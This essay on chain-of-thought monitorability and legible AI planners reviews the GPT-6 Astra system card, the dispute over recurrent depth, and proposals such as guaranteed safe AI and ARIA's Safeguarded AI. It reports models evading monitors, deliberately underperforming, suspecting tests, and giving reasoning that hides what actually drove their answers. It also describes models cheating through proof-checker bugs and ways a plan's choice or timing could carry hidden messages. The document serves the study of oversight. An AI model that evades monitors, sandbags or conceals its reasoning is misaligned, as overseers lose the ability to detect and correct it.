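OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports similar tests of Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At most lengths of reasoning, full monitors and monitors that read only the chain of thought both scored lower on Astra than on Sol. Action-only monitors scored higher on Astra.

The reasoning-only scores fell mostly because Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes none. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, the gap between Astra and Sol closed in several tests. But in ordinary use, at the same medium effort setting, Astra's reasoning is much shorter than Sol's, and its scores were lower on almost every test.

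In two tests, one of destructive actions and one of whether a patient's stated opinion influenced the model's medical answers, the gap remained even at longer, equal lengths. The patient's opinion did influence the answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Even so, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, which is one reason the action-only monitors improved.

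The table shows other changes measured by OpenAI and two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

| Measurement | Astra | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that obeyed an instruction about its form or content (OpenAI) | 60.9% | 16.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| The same ability in AISI's test | 93% | 48% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Length of mathematics problem solved without written working (AISI, September) | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
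| Runs in which the reasoning mentioned a possible test (Apollo Research) | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |

The first two rows measure *controllability*, a model's ability to shape its own chain of thought on request, for example by reasoning only in lower-case letters or avoiding certain words. In March 2026, OpenAI found that 13 reasoning models followed such instructions in only 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of cases. It took this as good news, because a model that cannot keep to lower case probably cannot keep a plan out of its reasoning either. Astra, however, can solve a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters throughout its reasoning. The OpenAI percentages in the table cover reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, because long reasoning is harder to control and Astra would otherwise benefit from writing less.

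When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, monitors that read only its reasoning caught it less often than they caught Sol. Monitors that also read Astra's actions usually caught sabotage but often missed deliberate underperformance.

The third row shows how long a strong student would need for the competition mathematics problems that a model can solve half the time when it has to answer immediately. AISI's December results give about 40 minutes for Astra, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. AISI warned in September that its estimate for Astra could be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. Because these are human working times, they can't be converted directly into opaque serial depth.

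Longer reasoning still seems to need text. OpenAI asked Astra to work secretly on mathematics problems during a coding task. The problems take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A full monitor that was looking for unrelated mathematics detected the secret work every time. This is encouraging, though a monitor in real use would not know what to look for.

### Models that suspect a test

Every result of this kind is weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it otherwise would. At the highest effort setting, Astra mentioned a possible test in its reasoning in 50.6 per cent of Apollo's runs. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

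These percentages count only suspicions that the model wrote down. Since Astra writes less and can do more without writing, it may also suspect a test in runs where it doesn't say so. A lower percentage for a later model could therefore mean either that the tests had become more realistic or that the model had stopped mentioning its suspicions.

AISI also examined whether people could follow the reasoning Astra does write down. They generally could, but its writing was more compressed than earlier models' and had more unclear phrases. Monitoring is harder for outsiders because OpenAI normally gives them summaries instead of the raw reasoning. In AISI's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing.

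AISI had expected monitoring to become harder. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without intervention. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

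### The dispute over recurrent depth

A few days before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, or looped layers. The news alarmed many safety researchers. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect how well reasoning could be monitored.

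Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, collected the first reactions for Fortune. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique potentially reckless. He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Several experts were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

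OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that monitoring was getting harder, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture. A few days later, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gave three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages in training, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised.
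- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining lets models do much more without writing anything down.

His statement about depth reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, had called the original report very bad if true but now described the increase in depth as minor. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that having about twice as many effective layers as GPT-4 did not worry him much, but that a slide towards many loops would be very bad. Both comments appear in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a more sceptical commentary on the forum LessWrong.

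The commentary argues that greater capability explains much of the decline, but not all of it. Based on past trends, it estimates that Astra should have been able to solve problems of five to nine minutes without writing, but the actual figure was 31 minutes. This estimate is one person's reading of the trend, and the gap would shrink if Astra had seen some of the problems before. The commentary's stronger argument is that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI reported in March that such training reduces a model's control. OpenAI confirms the increase and says it is still investigating the cause.

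One possible cause is that OpenAI accidentally rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself, which would teach a model to manage what it writes. OpenAI had made this mistake with some earlier models. It concluded that the effects were probably small, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed. The reviewer said that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the mistake had caused. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning.

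### What architecture explains

Two months after the dispute, OpenAI published a broader investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It examines two warning signs, which are a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its control over the reasoning it writes. The table gives the main findings. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

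| Change | Warning sign that increases |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | Reasoning without writing |
| Some changes of architecture | Reasoning without writing |
| Reinforcement learning | Control over the reasoning, in some cases |
| Training on data that models generated | Control over the reasoning, in some cases |

These findings partly support both sides. The system card denies only that architecture caused the increase in *control*, and the study also links control to training. There is little evidence that the loops caused Astra's jump from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent. But the study also shows that architecture can improve a model's ability to reason without writing, which is the most likely explanation for Astra's short and empty chains of thought. This makes Pachocki's broader claim, that the decline does not depend on architecture, harder to defend.

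Pachocki's figure for depth doesn't settle the matter either, because a factor of two is not obviously negligible. Rauno Arike roughly estimated that the length of task open models could complete without writing out their reasoning doubled with each 1.3-fold increase in layers. If extra layers were the whole cause, doubling the depth would make the tasks about six times as long. In AISI's September test, the length increased by a factor of 8.6 from Sol to Astra. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect of the loops, since deeper open models differ in other ways too, and Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol.

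OpenAI's summary of the study does not divide Astra's decline among the four causes. A direct way to do so would be to train two equally capable models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and compare how much each can do without writing. Only OpenAI could run that comparison for Astra, because it has not published the model's design.

The study gives more support to OpenAI's general warning that chains of thought are likely to become less useful for monitoring as models get more intelligent. If better pretraining alone lets models do more reasoning without writing it out, a ban on loops would slow this decline but not stop it.

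Training can also make models easier to monitor, at least in small experiments. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model's chain of thought for being informative about its output. The reward does not involve a monitor, so the model has no direct incentive to fool one. The researchers tried this on three models that they had made less monitorable in different ways, and it improved monitorability in all three. It may work less well on a model like Astra, whose reasoning became less informative for reasons that OpenAI has not fully identified.

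### How robots compare

A monitor has about as much information about an end-to-end policy as it would about a language model whose reasoning was hidden. For the warehouse robot, the monitor would see the camera images and the wheel speeds. Guan and colleagues use action-only monitoring to estimate how well developers could monitor models that stopped reasoning in text. Its low scores suggest that policies that never reasoned in text would also be hard to monitor.

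The warning applies mainly to questions about motives. A monitor can tell whether the robot is about to enter the marked zone from its position and speed alone, which separate sensors can supply. The robot's actions reveal much less about why it drove slowly during a safety test. OpenAI has the same difficulty with deliberate underperformance, which looks like a lack of ability to anyone who sees only the results. Probes inside the network might help, as they did for the Sokoban player, but researchers would have to check that each one detects something the policy uses.

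A modular robot gives the monitor a position estimate, a predicted path and a planned route. If the planner's output goes straight to the motors, the monitor can read what causes the robot's next movement, whereas a language model's chain of thought may not be what produced its action. The monitor can also compare each prediction with what happens a moment later. A wrong position estimate will still mislead the monitor, as will any information that joint training of the modules has hidden in these values.

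Guan and colleagues' score would work for all these agents, because it requires only a known fact about the run and a monitor that tries to infer it. A monitor that reads the planned route should be better at predicting whether the robot will enter the zone in the next ten seconds than one that reads only wheel speeds. But a route contains only positions and times. Investigators have found things in chains of thought that they had not known to look for, such as a model's suspicion that it was being tested, and a planner built to output routes has no way to express such a suspicion.

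## Should developers build legible planners on purpose?

Most companies build the most capable agent they can and then look for ways to check it. Some researchers want developers to plan for checking from the start, by building agents whose goals, predictions or plans a person or program can examine. The case for this is strong where engineers already have good models of the agent's environment, as they do for much software and some machinery. It is weaker for agents that deal with people and the open world. For those, it may be more practical to keep using today's language models and preserve the readability of their reasoning.

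### What each proposal would build

Guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, relies on a world model that people can inspect, a written specification and a verifier. In a typical version, a powerful AI system, which can be unreadable, must submit each plan with a proof that, according to the world model, the plan meets the specification. A small program checks the proof and blocks the plan if the check fails. While the plan runs, a monitor compares the world model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup system takes over if they diverge. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to early bridge building, in which about a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within a decade and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent.

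In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that building AI to provably meet human requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled general AI, and that doing so will soon be feasible.

Eric Drexler's 2023 open agency model divides an agent's work among many AI systems. Some propose plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan, and separate systems carry it out within a budget and a deadline. The plans are readable because the critics and the people have to read them. No single system needs a long-term goal, though systems with similar training may share blind spots.

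In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and answer questions but pursue no goals. One part would generate theories that fit the evidence, and another would use them to estimate probabilities. Scientist AI could then guard an ordinary agent by blocking actions that are too likely to cause harm. Suppose it has three theories about a warehouse floor, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, under which a certain route has a 0, 1 and 50 per cent chance of causing harm, respectively. The overall risk is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.3 per cent, whereas a guard that used only the most likely theory would estimate the risk as zero.

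Yann LeCun's 2022 design has a planner that searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost:

minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where each state sₜ₊₁ is the world model's prediction from sₜ and the action aₜ.

C combines the cost of failing at the task with fixed "guardrail" costs for unsafe states. The objective is explicit, but the states are learned lists of numbers, so a guardrail against hitting people needs another network to recognise people in those lists. MuZero's internal states pose the same problem. If the costs are added, the planner will also choose a plan with a small violation whenever the violation lowers the task cost by more than it raises the guardrail cost.

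Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read in full. She pointed out that an explanation added to an unreadable model must sometimes be wrong, because a perfectly faithful one could replace the model. Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. These three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts used.

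| Proposal | What people or programs can check | What can stay unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | World model, specification and proof | The system that proposes plans |
| Drexler | Plans, criticisms and budgets | The systems that write them |
| Bengio | Theories and probabilities | The networks that produce them |
| LeCun | The objective | The predicted states |
| Rudin | The whole model | Nothing |

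Only Rudin's proposal requires the model that makes the decisions to be readable. Her example used a few facts from a table, and the decision trees for walking and running robots suggest that readable models get much worse, or much longer, on harder tasks.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of guaranteed safe AI is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to build a gatekeeper, use it to control something like an electricity grid, and so persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

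ARIA has since changed the plan twice. In November 2025 it cancelled a competition to train specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved £18 million from this work to software tools for writing models and proofs. It later dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems and made cybersecurity the first application, although existing projects continue. In one, researchers have interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate.

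Nora Ammann, who took over as director when Dalrymple became an adviser, gives a further reason in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to its own *Safeguarded AI*. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

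ARIA stopped before trying a gatekeeper for physical systems at scale, so these changes do not show that such gatekeepers are impossible. But the changes mean the programme may end without the demonstration that sceptics asked for.

### Would learning beat any structure that people build?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that building human knowledge into AI helps at first and holds it back later. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that took advantage of more computing power eventually performed better. If he is right, a planner with a hand-written world model will fall behind a network that learns everything.

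Ammann (2025) answers this criticism in an earlier essay, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He reads the lesson as an argument against hand-coded rules of thumb and in favour of learning and search. Guaranteed safe AI would use both, since AI systems would help to write the world models and search for the proofs.

This reply answers the concern about the cost of building a world model, but the agent might still perform worse if it has to act through one. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, expects it would. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. The experiments on ARC-AGI-3 give his view some support, because the strongest agent completed every level with or without a coded world model.

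Both sides could learn from comparing equally large agents on the same tasks, with some agents able to act only through a readable model. If the performance gap shrank as computing power grew, Sutton's argument would be much weaker here. If the gap widened, legible planners would probably be used only where regulators required them.

### Can a world model be accurate enough and still readable?

Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols, so it can guarantee only what happens in a simplified model of the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that certain bugs would not make its software fail, but nobody proved that the craft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth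 of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

Dickson thinks the threats people worry about most are far harder to model than a landing. To predict exactly what a new virus does to a person, he argues, a program would have to simulate a body of some 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life. The program would also need data on the body's starting state, and mapping a millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

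Ammann replies that a safety proof needs a model that is never wrong, but the model doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. For a virus, she suggests comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of a human cell, to check whether any could help the virus enter the cell. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body.

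The proof about the robot in the aisle relied on the same idea. It is hard to choose limits that are wide enough to be true but narrow enough to be useful. For example, a braking shield that allows for ice makes a vehicle brake far too early on a dry road. Ammann's virus check also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson points out that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, so the sequence would not have to get in by itself.

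Some of the dispute comes from different readings of the proposals. Dickson describes supporters as promising a failure rate of zero, but Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the ARIA programme, replies that the 2024 paper allows specifications with a stated probability of harm. Hatfield-Dodds says that Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans, which he considers far beyond current biology. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro says they meant only that a safety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would provably make nothing else. An engineer could plausibly prove that today, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

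A world model that covered the open world might also be as hard to read as the policy it was meant to check. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model of the world can be simpler than a good policy, since the rules of chess are much shorter than a program that plays chess well. Chess is a favourable example because people wrote its rules, and no comparable set of rules exists for a kitchen or a negotiation. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that whether the model is simpler may vary by domain, and that only experiments can settle the question.

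Ammann therefore recommends the approach for domains that science understands well and that are not chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do. Hatfield-Dodds finds this frustrating because, he says, supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about powerful AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann answers that protecting water supplies, power grids and software would reduce the damage that any dangerous AI could do. That is a good reason to fund the work, but protecting those systems would not make the dangerous AI itself easier to verify.

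Hatfield-Dodds has bet $10,000 against $1,000 from one of the 2024 paper's authors that, by the end of 2026, nobody will have made several copies of a mechanical lock whose design comes with a proof that it cannot be picked. If someone has, the result depends on whether experts pick the lock by the end of 2027. A lock has few parts and obeys familiar mechanics, so a failure would make proofs about more complicated machines look less feasible. A success would show that people can define an attack such as "picking" well enough for a proof to withstand inventive opponents.

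### Can anyone write the right specification?

Even with a perfect world model, developers would still have to define harm. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, because a real photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context. Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental as well as practical limits.

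Ammann replies that engineers do not have to specify everything people value. They can define states that a system must never enter, as with the warehouse zone, and state the task separately. An even weaker requirement is that a backup controller could still recover control after each step, as in the black-box Simplex design. That approach also weakens Dickson's objection that guarantees will last only for short periods, because a proof about the next two steps is enough if the program renews it at every step.

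Anyone can also read and criticise a written specification. A company that trains a model on a list of principles cannot show exactly how the principles affect the model's behaviour. But readers can easily miss an error in a precise rule, as the mistranslated formulas for language-model agents showed.

A capable system might also hide something harmful in a plan that meets the specification. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that no other plan meets it. The system can then only give that plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,000 plans were acceptable, its choice among them could convey about ten bits (log₂ 1,000), enough for a short code. The time the system takes to reply could also carry information. Few tasks have a single correct answer, however. A program that sorts a list can be written in many ways, and one reader of Ammann's essay asked what share of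 economically valuable work could meet such a requirement.

Adversarial tests could show how serious this problem is in practice. Outsiders would search for harmful plans that satisfy a published specification, and engineers would repair the specification after each discovery. If discoveries became rare, the objection would be weaker for that domain. If each repair opened new gaps, as retraining KataGo did, engineers would have reason to doubt specifications for open-ended tasks.

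### Would developers accept the cost?

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that a restricted system would stay restricted. Anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and running its answer as a command. Developers who find verified systems slow or limited could do this, or choose another design. The concern is reasonable because CaMeL and certified training both reduce performance.

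Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of proof to fall with repeated use. Suppose a world model and specification for an electricity grid cost £10 million, and checking each new controller against them costs £100,000. If thorough testing costs £2 million per controller, proof is cheaper in total from the sixth controller onwards. Moon and Varshney's proof about a small harness already saves work in this way. The saving disappears if the surroundings change so often that engineers have to keep rewriting the world model.

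Dalrymple and colleagues also want sufficiently dangerous AI to meet strict standards, as aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices already must. A rule that applied to every competitor would reduce the incentive to switch designs, but it would not bind developers in countries that had no such rule.

Rudin disputes that readable models have to perform worse, at least on tables of meaningful data. It would help to settle the matter if, as she proposes, any organisation that introduces an unreadable model for an important decision had to report how well readable alternatives perform. At present nobody has to make that comparison, so a company may be paying for an unreadable model that performs no better than a readable one.

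### What AI-written proofs change

Until recently, proofs took so much work that engineers could write them only for small, critical programs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C code. Its proof took roughly 20 person-years. In a US military research programme called HACMS, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

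AI has made proofs much easier to produce. In early 2025, Ammann described AI progress as rapid, noting that systems had gone from solving 26 per cent of a set of competition-level problems to 63 per cent within a year. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and others checked the formal proof in Lean. Proofs about software are usually long and tedious rather than deep, so they should suit AI well. Language models have already written proofs for controllers, as in LLM2Cert.

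ARIA's eight projects will test whether this works for large programs in everyday use. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the teams work in eight-week sprints so that they can raise their targets as AI improves. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for power, water and air-traffic systems that now send their signals over the internet. He also argues that proofs are a better training signal than tests. A model can pass tests by handling only the cases they contain, but a proof has to cover every case.

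A model could still cheat by exploiting a bug in the proof checker. OpenAI has reported several bugs in Lean that would let it accept a false proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* notes that it is unclear whether people found all of these bugs deliberately or some came to light because models were cheating in training. Its authors have bet on whether such cheating will get past a quick review by human experts. Checking important proofs with a second, independently written program would make such cheating much harder.

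Even when proofs become easier to produce, they do not show whether the specification and the world model are right. A verified firewall that follows its policy perfectly will still let an attacker in if the policy leaves the wrong connection open. In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would help enough with modelling and specification before it became superintelligent. Ammann now makes a similar point, that as AI takes over the proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people need to examine carefully.

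She is more hopeful that AI can help with those too. It could draft parts of a model, or show people a surprising case that their specification allows. She would not let AI do all the modelling, because its mistakes, or its own aims, could shape the standard it has to meet. The coded world models for ARC-AGI-3 predicted none of the agents' losses, which is a reason for caution.

Proofs also describe a design, and Dickson asks how anyone can know that a given machine matches it. For software, a digital signature can link the proof to one exact version of the program. Hardware is harder to check because an inspector might have to take the machine apart. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant chips, which would be part of what has to be trusted.

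The most informative evidence would be a record of how verified systems fail in use. More AI-written proofs would help if attackers mostly got in through unverified parts, but if they mostly got in through errors in specifications and assumptions, cheaper proofs would add little, and money would be better spent on finding those errors.

### Keeping language models and their readable reasoning

Korbak and colleagues took a middle position in 2025. They accepted that developers will keep building agents on language models and asked them to preserve what monitors can already read. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's looped layers made this request more urgent, because outsiders could not check OpenAI's claims about the design.

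A few days after Astra's release, Redwood Research set out what companies should disclose. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) makes three requests:

- *Report depth.* Companies would publish the opaque serial depth of their leading models, preferably as a multiple of the depth of an open model. An outside organisation would verify the figures. It would not need to see the designs, because it could interview employees and let them report false statements in confidence.
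- *Share evidence about monitoring.* Outside experts would see the full results of the company's tests, run their own and publish their findings, perhaps every six months.
- *Publish a policy.* Each company would say which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is still easy to monitor, and how it weighs monitoring against performance.

The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes used only inside the company. Stopping work on an unreadable design is easier at the prototype stage than after release. Redwood Research also wants companies to disclose whether agents exchange internal numbers instead of text, because this can hide communication while adding little depth.

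The proposed tests give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. Testers first ask the model to complete the secret task without alerting a monitor. They then improve the instructions, and finally train the model to evade the monitor, in case the model was underperforming on purpose.

Companies' stated policies are less specific, and neither Google DeepMind's nor OpenAI's specifies how much depth would be too much. In the 2025 revision of its safety framework, Google DeepMind treats chain-of-thought monitoring as a first defence against deceptive models and says that more may be needed once models can reason in ways a monitor cannot follow. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself. Its comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's is close to the kind of figure Redwood Research wants, but outsiders cannot turn the comparison into a number because GPT-4's design is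 secret.

Lawyers have added the argument that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make this case in *Suspicious Minds*, pointing to the agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026. In *The Real Problem with AI Might Be a Legal One*, Charles (2026) explains why negligence can be hard to prove. An injured person generally has to connect the harm to a failure to take reasonable care, but if one automated system acted on another's output, the evidence for that connection may never have been recorded.

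Readable reasoning could supply some of this evidence, though a court could not assume that the reasoning actually caused the action. The harness's record of tool calls shows more reliably what happened but gives much less information about why. Lawmakers could also make companies liable even when they were not careless, as many countries do for defective products. Victims would then depend less on the agent's reasoning. The legal case for readable reasoning would be stronger if investigators regularly failed to establish fault from tool calls alone.

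Limits on architecture might also achieve little if better pretraining has a larger effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's tests could show how much depth matters. If monitors caught deep models as often as shallow ones, even after the models were trained to evade them, developers would have little reason to restrict depth. If shallow models also learned to evade the monitors, limiting depth would not be enough, and developers would have to rely more on checks that do not depend on the model's reasoning.
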